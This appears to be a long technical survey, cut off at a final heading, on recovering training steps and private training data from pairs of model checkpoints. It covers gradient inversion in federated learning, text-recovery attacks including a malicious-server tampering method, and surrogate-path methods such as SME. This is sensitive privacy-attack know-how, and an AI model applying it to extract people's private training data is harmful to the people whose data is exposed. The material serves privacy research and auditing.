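# Reconstructing training trajectories between known weight checkpoints

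## The problem of recovering the steps between two sets of weights

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training finds useful values for the weights in many small steps, more than a million for some language models. In each step, the network processes a few examples and the training program slightly adjusts every weight. Developers discard almost all of the intermediate weights, but they may save occasional copies and publish one or two, often only those from before and after a stretch of training. Anyone can compute the net change in each weight from such a pair, but the pair doesn't include the values in between or the examples that produced the change.

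People try to recover the steps between two sets of weights for different reasons, but they all face the same mathematical problem. Privacy researchers want to know whether a participant who shares only weights has revealed the private data behind them. Researchers who work with published models want to know what undisclosed data the developer used. Auditors need to check that a training run happened as its owner describes.

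### How training moves the weights

The loss is a number that measures how far the network's output on some examples lies from the desired output; lower is better. Its gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a small group of examples, the batch, computes the gradient of the average loss on it, and moves each weight a little in the opposite direction. The learning rate, η, sets the length of the move. Write θₜ for the weights after step t, and gₜ for the gradient on batch t at the weights from which that step starts. Then

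θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η gₜ

This change is one update. The full sequence θ₀, θ₁, …, θₙ is the trajectory, and its first and last members are the endpoints. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment.

Large models rarely train with plain SGD. Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running total in which older gradients fade by a fixed factor at each step. Kingma and Ba (2014) proposed Adam, an optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates) that keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. Adam divides the average gradient by the square root of the average square, so each weight effectively has its own learning rate. AdamW, a common variant, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay).

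### The endpoint identity

Write out the SGD equation for all n steps and add the lines together. Every intermediate set of weights appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves

θ₀ − θₙ = η (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

Initial weights minus final weights equal the learning rate times the sum of the gradients. If the learning rate changes during training, each gradient is multiplied by the rate at its own step before summing. Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026), in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, start from this identity and note that the total movement lies along the mean gradient of the whole path.

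The identity is exact, but it does not determine the individual steps. An observer with both endpoints knows only the sum of the n vectors on the right side, and many different sets of vectors have the same sum. The gradient g₂ is also computed at θ₁, which the observer never saw and which depends on the first batch. A different guess about the first batch therefore changes the inferred contribution of the second, and so on to the end of the run.

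The problem would be much easier if gradients kept their direction throughout training. Each example would then push the weights the same way on every pass through the data, so its contributions would combine into one term, and the total movement would be a weighted sum of gradients at the known starting weights. In *Simulating Training Dynamics to Reconstruct Training Data from Deep Neural Networks*, Tian, Liu and colleagues report that gradients nearly keep their direction in multilayer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of fully connected layers. The approximation improves as the layers get wider. Tian and colleagues find reconstruction much harder for deeper networks, where gradient directions change during training.

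Momentum and Adam change the sum again. If the running total keeps a fraction β of its old value at each step, gradient gₜ keeps moving the weights after step t, and by step n it has been counted 1 + β + β² + … + βⁿ⁻ᵗ times. With β = 0.9, an early gradient counts almost ten times and the last one once. In *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics*, Ding (2026) writes each AdamW update as −η(û + λθ), where û is the direction given by Adam's averages and λ is the strength of the weight decay, so part of the movement depends on the size of the weights θ. Part also comes from gradients computed before the first checkpoint, because Adam's averages still include them. Ding points out that public releases usually contain the weights without these averages.

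Running training forwards is much easier than reconstructing it. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) observe in *SciCheck* that a few optimizer steps give the same result every time, up to floating-point rounding, if the starting state and batch order are fixed. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) reproduced 2,100 steps of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller dataset) bit for bit on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Training is a function from data and starting weights to final weights. Reconstruction tries to invert that function, but more than one input may lead to the same output. An answer is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the observations.

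### What an observer wants and what an observer sees

"Recovering the training" can mean recovering the weights at each hidden step (the path), the examples in each batch, or summary facts about the data, such as the share of news, code or fiction. These targets differ in difficulty, and recovering one does not necessarily recover the others. Someone who has the batches in order, the starting state and the training settings can rerun the training to obtain the path, but the path alone is not always enough to recover the batches. A summary can be recoverable even when no single example is. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), for instance, tries to recover only the proportions in which a developer mixed several kinds of text.

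In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) set a looser goal, which is to find data that work as well for fine-tuning as the originals did. Such data are useful, but finding them is not the same as recovering the originals. In *SoK*, a survey of data reconstruction attacks, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated a set of images on which a new classifier trained to high accuracy, although the images looked nothing like the real training set.

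The amount of information the observer has varies just as much. At one extreme, the observer sees every step, as can happen in federated learning. A central server sends a shared model to many participants, such as phones or hospitals, and each trains it on private data and returns a result instead of the data. If the result is the gradient of a single step, the server receives each of that participant's updates separately and can attempt gradient inversion, the recovery of training examples from the gradient they produced. Wang and Su (2026), in *TIP*, make the usual assumption that the server is "honest-but-curious", meaning that it follows the protocol but also analyzes whatever it receives.

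Users of fully open models have only checkpoints that are many training steps apart. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a language-model release that includes the checkpoints and data from every training stage. The *SwaFlow* (2026) suite provides 386 full training states, saved every 40 billion tokens (word fragments) or, in places, every 20 billion, along with the order of the data. The gaps can be very uneven. For the Pythia models, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses checkpoints at steps 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, then mostly every 10,000 steps up to step 143,000. The first two gaps are single updates, while each 10,000-step gap leaves out 9,999 intermediate states.

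Auditors also hold spaced checkpoints, usually with much more information about the run. Nguyen and colleagues have the trainer commit to checkpoints and batches during training, and a verifier then re-executes randomly chosen short segments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers the same idea between states. A data center's operator would hand over a full training transcript for partial re-running at a site both sides trust, and individual chips might save occasional snapshots of the weights in their memory. These auditors test a claimed history and don't have to construct one themselves. For that purpose, the content of the checkpoints matters as much as their spacing. Xia and colleagues require the optimizer's averages, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the dataset, and write that a "model-only snapshot is insufficient".

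An observer who has only the starting and final weights can't see any of the steps between them. The federated server is in this position under federated averaging (FedAvg), the more common arrangement, in which each participant takes several private steps and sends back only the resulting weights. A user of open weights is in the same position when a developer publishes a base model and its fine-tuned version but not the fine-tuning data. Morris and colleagues give Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples; they also assume that the observer knows the optimizer and the number of steps. Huang and colleagues describe the two endpoints as having "no record of the path between them", and use a surrogate path, an invented curve between the endpoints. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) uses no path and searches for examples whose gradients in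 the finished model can add up to the weight difference.

The observer with the least information has only the final weights, as does anyone who downloads a model whose developer never published the starting weights. Wen and colleagues compare ten attacks, of which eight use a finished model and two use a change in a model or its gradient.

### Two steps worked by hand

A model with a single weight shows what each level of observation is worth. Let the loss on an example x be ½(θ − x)², so that the gradient is θ − x and every step pulls the weight towards the current example. Take a learning rate of 0.1, one example per batch, and a start at θ₀ = 0. The first step gives θ₁ = 0.1x₁. The second gives

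θ₂ = θ₁ − 0.1(θ₁ − x₂) = 0.9θ₁ + 0.1x₂ = 0.09x₁ + 0.1x₂

The older example has the smaller coefficient because the second step pulled the weight a tenth of the way from θ₁ towards x₂. Had both gradients been taken at θ₀, the coefficients would be equal. Now suppose the observer knows the start and finds θ₂ = 0.19. These three histories all fit, as do infinitely many others:

| x₁ | x₂ | Hidden weight θ₁ | Final weight θ₂ |
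|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.19 |

Neither the examples nor the path is identifiable, because one equation cannot determine two unknowns. The equation does determine a weighted average of the two examples, with slightly more weight on the later one. Dividing the equation by 0.19 shows that this average equals exactly 1, which holds for every history in the table.

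If the observer also sees θ₁ = 0.1, they can recover both examples, x₁ = 0.1/0.1 = 1 and x₂ = (0.19 − 0.09)/0.1 = 1. In a run of four steps, a checkpoint in the middle would split the problem into two independent halves, but each half would still have one equation for two examples. If each batch held several examples, even seeing the weights after every step would reveal only the mean of each batch.

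Take away the starting weight and the equation becomes

θ₂ = 0.81θ₀ + 0.09x₁ + 0.1x₂

with one unknown more. The weight may have started at 0.19 and met two examples equal to 0.19, in which case it never moved at all. The weighted average that both endpoints had fixed is gone too. In this model the influence of the start shrinks by a tenth with every step, so a long run would nearly erase it. Real networks are less forgiving: Nguyen and colleagues note that two runs of the same procedure from different random starts land on different and equally valid weights.

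A real network also gives the observer more equations than the example does, because it has thousands to billions of weights and each supplies one. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains only 3,072 numbers, so the equations can easily outnumber the unknowns, which is why gradient inversion can work at all. Having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution, however, because the equations may be redundant, and different batches can still produce the same update.

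### Measuring a reconstruction

The usual starting point for images is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and the reconstruction. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the MSE on a logarithmic scale in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1, *LightSplit* (2026) defines it as PSNR = −10 log₁₀(MSE), so higher values mean a closer match. A typical pixel error of a tenth of the brightness range gives 20 dB, and ordinary compressed photographs have a PSNR between 30 and 50 dB. The best method that Ghosh and Bhattacharya tested reached 26.52 dB on small colour images after 100 hidden steps, or a typical error of about 5% of the range.

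PSNR treats all pixel errors alike, whether or not they make the image look worse. The structural similarity index (SSIM) instead compares brightness, contrast and structure. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfect structural similarity. *Differential Privacy* (2025), a study of gradient leakage, prefers SSIM because MSE can disagree with human judgement.

Both measures compare only two images at a time, so they can make an attack look more successful than it is. Wen and colleagues therefore also report coverage, the fraction of the training set that is the closest match to at least one reconstruction. They tested DeepDream on a face classifier. DeepDream adjusts an image until a trained classifier confidently assigns it to a chosen class. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, the average SSIM rose from 0.079 to 0.346, which by itself would suggest that the attack had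 improved, but coverage fell from 100% to under 7%.

The right measure for estimates of a data mixture is the mean absolute error between true and estimated shares. This error depends on the number of categories, so it is hard to interpret without the error from guessing equal shares as a baseline. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, that baseline was 0.220 with three categories and 0.069 with ten.

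The standard measure for comparing weight changes is cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Attackers commonly minimise one minus the cosine similarity between the change that candidate data would cause and the change they observed. Tian and colleagues instead use it to measure how much the direction of a single example's gradient changes between one pass through the data and another. Cosine similarity ignores length, so an update of the wrong size can still score 1. It also compares only the weight changes, not the data behind them. All three histories in the table above reproduce the observed change exactly, but two of them have the wrong examples if the truth was (1, 1).

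## What consecutive and closely spaced checkpoints reveal

The smallest gap between two checkpoints is a single training step. With plain SGD, the update equation then has only one unknown left, and rearranging it gives the batch gradient:

gₜ = (θₜ₋₁ − θₜ) / η

Apart from rounding, the result is exact, and it requires only the two sets of weights and the learning rate. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) turns it into an attack by one participant on the others, which works even if the server follows the protocol. In its version of the protocol, each participant computes one gradient per round and the server sends everyone the updated weights. A curious participant subtracts each broadcast from the one before and divides by η, which gives the average gradient over all participants. The participant can then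 remove its own contribution to get the average for everyone else.

With momentum, each step follows a running total of gradients, the velocity vₜ = βvₜ₋₁ + gₜ. Two consecutive checkpoints give vₜ, but calculating the gradient gₜ = vₜ − βvₜ₋₁ also requires vₜ₋₁, which can be found using the checkpoint one step earlier. Two checkpoints are enough for the first step of training, because the velocity starts at zero.

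### AdamW: a direction without a scale

Under AdamW, two consecutive checkpoints give the direction û in the update −η(û + λθ):

ûₜ = (θₜ₋₁ − θₜ) / η − λθₜ₋₁

Ding points out that this identity is exact algebra, provided the observer knows the learning rate η and the weight decay λ. Suppose a weight falls from 0.5 to 0.49895 with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1. The decrease divided by η is 1.05. Weight decay accounts for 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 of that, so û is 1.

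But û is not the gradient, because Adam has divided the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient (plus a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero). The first step shows how much information this division removes. Adam corrects its averages for having started at zero, so after one step they are g and g². *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) gives the resulting direction as g/(|g| + ε), with ε around 10⁻⁸. A gradient of 0.01 then gives 0.999999 and a gradient of 0.0001 gives 0.9999. In principle the observer could work out the size of the gradient from the shortfall below 1, but weights saved in 16 bits are much too coarse to show it, so the observer can recover little more than the sign.

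Later weight checkpoints don't reveal the gradient's scale. If every gradient of one weight had been a thousand times larger throughout the run, Adam's running average of the gradient and the square root of its running average of the squared gradient would both have been a thousand times larger, and apart from the effect of ε the weight would have moved in exactly the same way. An observer who has the running average of the gradient from before and after the step can get the gradient by subtraction, as with momentum, but releases that contain only weights don't allow this.

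Rounding can also erase an update entirely. Training programs usually adjust a high-precision copy of the weights, while many releases store 16 bits per weight, so a change smaller than the gap between neighbouring 16-bit numbers may not appear in the released file. The first two Pythia checkpoints are a single update apart, but *ULPack* (Srinivasan Ashok, 2026) found that almost none of the stored weights in the 1.4-billion-weight model differ between them. For nearly every weight, the two files therefore don't show the direction of the update.

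### From the gradient to the examples

In a fully connected layer, each neuron multiplies the inputs x by its weights w and adds a bias b to get z = w·x + b. Let c be the rate at which the loss rises with z. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights is c times x and the gradient for the bias is c, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input. If the input is (3, 5) and c is 0.2, the weight gradients are 0.6 and 1.0, the bias gradient is 0.2, and the ratios are 3 and 5. *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* (Wang, Lee and Lei, 2023) traces this observation to Phong and colleagues (2018).

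An observer with two SGD checkpoints doesn't need the learning rate, because it cancels in the ratio. After Adam's first step, however, the same ratio gives only the sign of each input. For an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, the sign shows only which pixels are not completely black.

With several examples in the batch, both gradients are sums over the examples, and the ratio is a mixture of the examples. The mixing proportions add to 1, but some can be negative. If the batch has two images, one with c = 0.2 and the other with c = −0.1, the ratio is twice the first image minus the second, which is usually not a possible image.

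Some neurons' gradients don't mix examples. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values of z with zero, and an example that leaves a neuron at zero contributes nothing to its gradient. If only one example in the batch activates a neuron, the ratio still gives that example exactly. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) collect these isolated examples first. They then infer each example's label, compute its gradient, and subtract that gradient from the total. This may leave only one example at a neuron that two had activated, so the process can continue. A false candidate would corrupt every later subtraction, so they first check that each candidate reproduces the observed bias gradients.

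They tested the method on a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden neurons and random, untampered starting weights. It recovered these shares of a batch:

| Dataset | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour images) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The sharp drop occurs because the chain runs out of isolated examples. In one batch of 256, the method recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 images in successive rounds and then stopped, with 195 still mixed together. It tends to recover unusual images first, because they activate neurons that few others do. The experiment also used 64-bit arithmetic and a network whose first layer reads the raw input, neither of which is available with a 16-bit checkpoint of a trained language model.

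*SPEAR* (2024) uses ReLU's zeros differently. The gradient of a fully connected layer is the product of two matrices, one of which contains the examples. It is easy to split the gradient into two factors of the right size, but this determines the examples only up to an unknown mixing matrix. *SPEAR* finds the mixing matrix using the zeros that ReLU leaves in the factor that doesn't contain the examples. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi say the method can recover up to about 25 ImageNet-sized images.

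### When recovery is provable

A failed attack can mean that the gradient doesn't determine the examples, or only that the search for them was too hard. Wang and colleagues argue that the search is usually to blame. They prove that a single gradient can be enough to recover a whole batch, under these conditions:

- The attacker sets the network's weights at random in a prescribed way.
- The hidden layer has at least roughly as many neurons as an example has numbers, d.
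- The batch is no larger than roughly the fourth root of d.
- No example is a weighted sum of the others.
- The activation function is neither linear nor quadratic.

The last condition matters because the activation determines what the gradient reveals about the inputs. With a linear activation, the gradient depends on the inputs only through their sum, weighted by the prediction errors, so no method could separate them. A quadratic activation reveals a weighted sum of the products of each input with itself. This sum determines the space that the examples span, but many other sets of examples span the same space. Activations with more complicated curves reveal a sum of three-way products, which can generally be split into its parts in only one way.

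The conditions are strict. For a 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph, the fourth root of d is about 7. The paper's main experiments use two artificial examples and 5,000 hidden neurons. Wang and colleagues also note that, for arbitrary weights, inverting the gradient of even one example is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their guarantee depends on choosing the weights, which someone who downloads two checkpoints from another developer's run cannot do.

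### Recovering text

A language model's finite vocabulary gives an attacker an advantage with text over images, because the attacker can test every token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model. *DAGER* (2024) tests embeddings against the gradient of a layer, which is built from the inputs that passed through that layer. As long as the batch has fewer tokens than the layer has dimensions, the gradient spans only part of the space, and tokens from the batch lie inside that part while nearly all others lie outside. Once there are enough tokens to span the whole space, every token in the vocabulary passes the test. According to *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026), *DAGER* recovers batches of up to 128 sequences almost perfectly.

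Shrikanth and colleagues get past this limit by subtraction, much as Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi do for images. In a model with separate input and output embeddings, only the tokens that occurred in the data have a non-zero gradient in the input table, which gives the attacker a word list. The attacker searches for candidate sentences built from this list, keeps those whose own gradients appear in the total at a consistent scale, subtracts them, and repeats the process. From totals containing up to four times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension, the attack recovered up to 80.2% of the sentences exactly and returned no false ones. It involved no tampering with the model and used only two consecutive sets of weights, the learning rate and the attacker's own gradient. The attack assumes plain SGD, one step per round and fine-tuning of all the weights.

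Many developers fine-tune only an adapter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common kind, freezes a large weight matrix and trains two narrow matrices whose product is added to it. The rank, their shared narrow dimension, is typically between 1 and 64. With LoRA, *DAGER*'s test works only if the number of tokens in the whole batch is no greater than the rank, so a single long sentence can exceed the limit at rank 16.

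Sami and colleagues get around this by assuming a malicious server that rigs the pretrained model before sending it out. The server inflates the signals that mark each word's position, so that each column of one adapter matrix receives a gradient dominated by one word. A rank-4 adapter then lets the server recover four words per layer block, or sixteen from four blocks. On sixteen-token texts from five datasets, the attack on the language model RoBERTa-base scored 0.98 to 1.0 on BLEU, which measures how well word sequences match, with 1 being perfect. On BERT-large it scored 0.73 to 0.82.

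Larger batches weaken even this attack, because each column holds the average of several words. The server also replaces the word embeddings with random ones, which are easier to tell apart in an average. It recovered 97.8% to 99.8% of the tokens in batches of 8 and 41.6% to 52.2% in batches of 64. The averages show which words stood at each position, but not which words belong to the same sentence.

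Using Adam instead of SGD makes almost no difference here. On 32-token texts, the attack recovered 78% of the tokens after one Adam step and 79% after one SGD step, because once the server has isolated an embedding, the signs of its entries are usually enough to identify it in the vocabulary. An honestly trained adapter isn't set up to isolate embeddings, so the *MineGrad* figures don't measure what an observer could recover from ordinary adapter checkpoints.

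### Estimating one step from distant checkpoints

When two checkpoints are more than one step apart, dividing their difference by the number of steps gives only the average update. Ding tries to improve on this by drawing a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of joined cubic pieces, through each weight's values at many checkpoints. The method then takes the difference between the curve's values at steps t and t + 1 and uses it in the AdamW identity as if it were a real update.

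To check the estimates, Ding trained a 70-million-weight Pythia model for 20,000 steps on Wikipedia text and recorded Adam's averages along the way. With checkpoints 250, 500 or 1,000 steps apart, the spline recovered 0.917 to 0.938 of the true value. A simple estimate from two checkpoints recovered 0.409 to 0.511.

These scores measure only a single number per step, which Ding calls the alignment force. It is −2η times the inner product of the weights with û, and it measures how strongly the optimizer is making the existing weights larger. Any part of û at right angles to the weights contributes nothing to the product, so two updates could have the same alignment force and still push the network towards quite different behaviour. The scores show that a smooth curve captures the growth of the weights well, but they don't show that it recovers any actual update, let alone a batch.

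Ding used spline estimates to reconstruct the typical size of the weights over time in the published Pythia-70M run. Even this one number becomes harder to estimate as checkpoints spread out. After step 30,000, where the checkpoints in that analysis were 20,000 to 43,000 steps apart, the error reached 15% to 24%, and it was largest where the gaps were widest.

### The size of an interval's change in bits

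Checkpoint compression gives another measure of what happens in a gap. Srinivasan Ashok built ULPack to store each checkpoint as its difference from the previous one, without losing a single bit. It counts how many representable numbers lie between a weight's old and new values, and uses the size of the old value to predict how large that count will be. Multiplying the compression ratio by the number of bits in the storage format gives the cost of the change in bits per weight:

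| Model and interval | Bits per stored weight | Bits per weight for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, step 1 to 2 | 16 | 0.07 |
| Pythia-1.4B, step 512 to 1,000 | 16 | 11.6 |
| BLOOM-176B, step 80,000 to 90,000 | 16 | 7.4 |
| BLOOM-176B, step 85,000 to 90,000 | 16 | 6.7 |
| BLOOM-176B, step 92,000 to 93,000 | 16 | 5.1 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 200 steps of reinforcement learning | 16 | 0.7 |
| MultiBERTs, step 80,000 to 100,000 | 32 | 25.3 |

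The BLOOM figures come from one of the 72 files in each checkpoint. The stage of training affects the size of the change between checkpoints as much as the spacing does. In Pythia-70M, the change over 1,000 steps fell from 13.4 bits per weight to 8.3 during the run, as the learning rate declined and the updates shrank relative to the weights.

The effect of spacing is also evidence of the path's shape between checkpoints. If every update pointed the same way, doubling the gap would double the change and add one bit per weight. If the updates had unrelated directions, as in a random walk, the change would grow by the square root of two, which adds half a bit. For Pythia-1.4B, each doubling between 1,000 and 10,000 steps added 0.42 to 0.55 bits. That is close to a random walk, in which the net movement over 1,000 equal steps is about 3% of the distance travelled. Most of the individual movements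 would then cancel out before the next checkpoint, and no smooth curve through the checkpoints could recover them. Knowing the change over the previous interval doesn't help much either. In a sample of BLOOM's weights, successive changes were only weakly related, and Srinivasan Ashok estimates that knowing the last one would save 0.073 bits per weight.

The first checkpoint and the compressed change together rebuild the second checkpoint exactly, so the compressed size is an upper limit on the information the second checkpoint can add to the first, including anything it reveals about the training data in between. For the first step of Pythia-1.4B, a standard compressor shrank the change to less than 0.01% of a 2.83-gigabyte checkpoint, or 283 kilobytes. No method can extract more information than that about the first batch from those two checkpoints. The change in the next step compressed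 to 0.07 bits per weight, which raises the limit to about 13 megabytes.

The true amount can be far below this limit. Suppose someone fine-tunes a billion-weight model on one sentence. Nearly every weight may shift, and the compressed change could fill hundreds of megabytes. But anyone with the sentence, the settings and the starting state could regenerate the change exactly, so it contains almost no information beyond the sentence. ULPack doesn't use the sentence, so it stores the final digits of each weight as if they were random. In the MultiBERTs models, which store 32 bits per weight, these digits make up 82% of the compressed file. Some of them may reflect random choices made during training, such as which neurons to switch off in a given step. Others depend on the data, but no one can decode them without already knowing the batch. Two batches with the same gradient would also leave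 the same digits.

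## Approximating the hidden path from its two ends

Under FedAvg, the server has a participant's weights θ₀ and θₙ but none of the weights in between. It usually also has the network's design, the number of images the participant holds and the training settings, which it often determines.

The path is easier to approximate here than between two distant checkpoints of a large language model. A language model trains on mostly new text at every step, and many of its updates cancel out. A participant with 50 images and batches of 10 goes through the same images every five steps, so its updates resemble one another more. The attacks below rely on this similarity to replace the n hidden states with one or a few invented ones, called surrogates. They then search for images that would produce the observed change from these surrogates.

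### Why one gradient at the start fails

The simplest attack divides the weight change by ηn, treats the result as a gradient at θ₀, and applies single-step gradient inversion. But the result is the mean gradient over the path, which equals the gradient at θ₀ only if n is 1 or the gradient never changes.

A model with two weights, u and v, shows the error. Let the loss be 2.5u² + 0.5v², so the gradient is (5u, v), and let the learning rate be 0.1. Each step halves u and reduces v by a tenth, so ten steps from (1, 1) lead to about (0.001, 0.349). The initial weights minus the final weights are (0.999, 0.651), where the first number is about 1.5 times the second. In the gradient at the start, (5, 1), it is five times the second. The cosine similarity between these two vectors is 0.93. They differ because u quickly got close to 0, where the loss is lowest, and then barely changed while v kept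 moving.

An attacker who treats the change as a gradient at the start will therefore look for data that give a ratio of 1.5 there. The true data give a ratio of 5, so they score worse than wrong data that give 1.5. Even a perfect reconstruction thus has a cosine loss (one minus the cosine similarity) above zero, which Zhu, Yao and Blaschko (2023) call the intrinsic objective error in *Surrogate Model Extension (SME)*.

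Zhu and colleagues measured the loss of image quality on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. With ten private images, the standard single-gradient attack, IG, reached a PSNR of 26.0 dB after 10 steps, 22.3 dB after 20 and 16.4 dB after 50. They describe images below 18 dB as visibly corrupted.

### Equal updates along a straight line

The server could avoid this error by rerunning the training on candidate images. *Approximate and Weighted Data Reconstruction Attack in Federated Learning* (Song, Wang and Zuazua, 2023) explains when this is possible. If the participant uses all its images in every step, the server can repeat the calculation exactly. If the participant makes only one pass (epoch) through several batches, the server can divide the candidate images into batches in the same way. But with several epochs and several batches, the participant reshuffles the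 images before each epoch, and the server never learns the order.

Their solution is to place the weights at the end of each epoch on the straight line between the endpoints. After epoch e out of E,

θ̃ₑ = θ₀ + (e/E)(θₙ − θ₀)

Every epoch then has the same update, (θₙ − θ₀)/E. The attack simulates one epoch from θ₀ and adjusts the candidate images until the simulated update matches this one. Song and colleagues credit Geng and colleagues with an earlier interpolation attack, which applied only to participants who use all their images in every step.

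Equal updates are a crude approximation. In the two-weight example, where each step is an epoch, the first update would be (0.100, 0.065) in size, while the real first step moved the weights by (0.5, 0.1). Dividing the total change by E also has no effect on the attack's cosine loss, which depends only on direction. When an epoch has one batch, the attack therefore still matches the direction of the whole change to that of a gradient at the starting weights. With several batches, it accounts for how the weights move within one simulated epoch, but not for how they move in later epochs. Song and colleagues consider the approximation reasonable for many epochs and a small learning rate, and they use a rate of 0.0001 in their experiments.

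The new attack was tested on ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, trained on ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. For eight images, eight epochs and four batches per epoch, it reached a PSNR of 13.49 dB. That corresponds to a typical pixel error of about a fifth of the brightness range, so the reconstructions are accurate enough to make out the main object in many pictures but are far from copies. In the same setting, Geng's interpolation reached 10.31 dB, and replaying the epochs with random batch orders reached 8.57 dB. With 128 images, 32 epochs and eight batches per epoch, the new attack fell to 10.57 dB.

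Much of the improvement came from a separate part of the method that gives some layers more weight in the loss. In a test on 16 images, interpolation alone recovered only coarse shapes. Giving later layers progressively more weight raised the PSNR by 23.5%.

### One learned point on the line

Zhu and colleagues keep the straight line but use it differently. Their method, SME, looks for one point on the line where the gradient has the same direction as the whole change:

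θ̂ = aθ₀ + (1 − a)θₙ, with a between 0 and 1

G(θ, X) is the gradient of the average loss on images X at weights θ. SME starts with a = 0.5 and random images X̂, and adjusts both to minimise the cosine loss between G(θ̂, X̂) and θ₀ − θₙ. A further term favours smooth images. Because SME keeps θ̂ on the line between θ₀ and θₙ, a is the only number it has to find besides the images. If θ̂ could be anywhere, SME would have far more extra numbers to adjust than the images contain, and it could match the weight change with the wrong images.

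With two weights and very small steps, such a point generally exists. Typically, the gradients at the two endpoints point to opposite sides of the line between them. The gradient changes continuously along the line, so somewhere in between it points along the line. In the example, this happens about 87% of the way from start to finish, at (0.133, 0.435). The gradient there is (0.667, 0.435), which has the required ratio of 1.5. Training never passed near that point. By the time v had fallen to 0.43, u was already down to 0.004.

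The argument can fail when there is a third weight. Zhu and colleagues imagine a path that climbs in a spiral and ends directly above its start. The net change points straight up, but every gradient on the line between the endpoints leans 45 degrees away from it, so the cosine similarity never exceeds 0.71. No loss function has gradients that turn this way, but the problem also occurs with real loss functions. If we add a third weight w to the example, also starting at 1, with loss w² and gradient 2w, the highest cosine similarity on the line is about 0.993, not 1.

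SME therefore depends on the path lying close to a two-dimensional plane. To test this, Zhu and colleagues recorded the true gradients of participants with 50 images from FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. In each of four training set-ups, a single plane captured more than 90% of the length of the gradients. After 50 full-batch steps, the gradient at the best point on the line had an average cosine similarity of 0.980 with the change in weights, compared with 0.867 at one end of the line.

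Searching for the value of a adds less than 1% to the computing time. On the ten CIFAR-100 images, SME reached 28.5, 26.9 and 24.2 dB after 10, 20 and 50 steps, and its gain over IG grew from 2.5 dB to almost 8 dB. With 50 images and 250 steps, it reached 18.3 dB against 12.1 dB for IG, barely above the level at which the pictures break down.

### Letting the point leave the line

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory-Aware Information Matching for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, drop the restriction to the line. Their method, NL-SME, has changed considerably between versions of the paper, and comparisons in later work use an early version.

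The early version draws a quadratic Bézier curve, a smooth arc that starts at one endpoint, ends at the other and bends towards a control point P:

θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₀ + 2t(1 − t)P + t²θₙ, with t between 0 and 1

The attack learns P and t together with the images, but it still evaluates the gradient at only one point, θ(t). Since P can be any set of weights, the curve mainly lets that point lie off the straight line between the endpoints. A penalty keeps P close to their midpoint. The early version also multiplies each component of the gradient by its own learned factor before comparing it with the change in weights. This calibration is meant to reduce the influence of unreliable components, but it also adds as many free parameters as the network has weights.

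The current version calculates the gradient at two states on opposite sides of a centre c, which may lie off the line:

c = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθₙ + q

Here q is the displacement from the line, and a penalty keeps it small. With the two states at c + δ and c − δ, the attack compares the change with the average

½[G(c + δ, X̂) + G(c − δ, X̂)]

It learns the distance between the states and uses no calibration factors.

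Xia and colleagues tested the two ideas separately on CIFAR-100 with 50 images and 100 steps:

| Surrogate | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|
| One state on the line | 21.54 |
| Two states centred on the line | 24.17 |
| One state off the line | 25.03 |
| Two states centred off the line | 26.12 |

The second state doubles the number of gradients per iteration, but the extra computation doesn't explain its benefit. The single displaced state reached only 24.96 dB with twice as many iterations. As Zhu and colleagues had expected, leaving the surrogate unconstrained does harm. Without the penalty on q, the two-state attack fell to 20.83 dB, below the result for one state on the line.

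Xia and colleagues also give a bound that explains why it is difficult to approximate a long path with a single surrogate. Suppose moving the weights by some distance changes the gradient by at most L times that distance. Then the gradient at the surrogate differs from the mean gradient by at most L times the surrogate's average distance from the hidden states, plus an error from the random choice of batches. If the hidden states are spread far apart, no point can be close to all of them. The bound applies only to one state and the true images, and it doesn't guarantee that the attack finds those images.

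### Averaging the gradient along a curve

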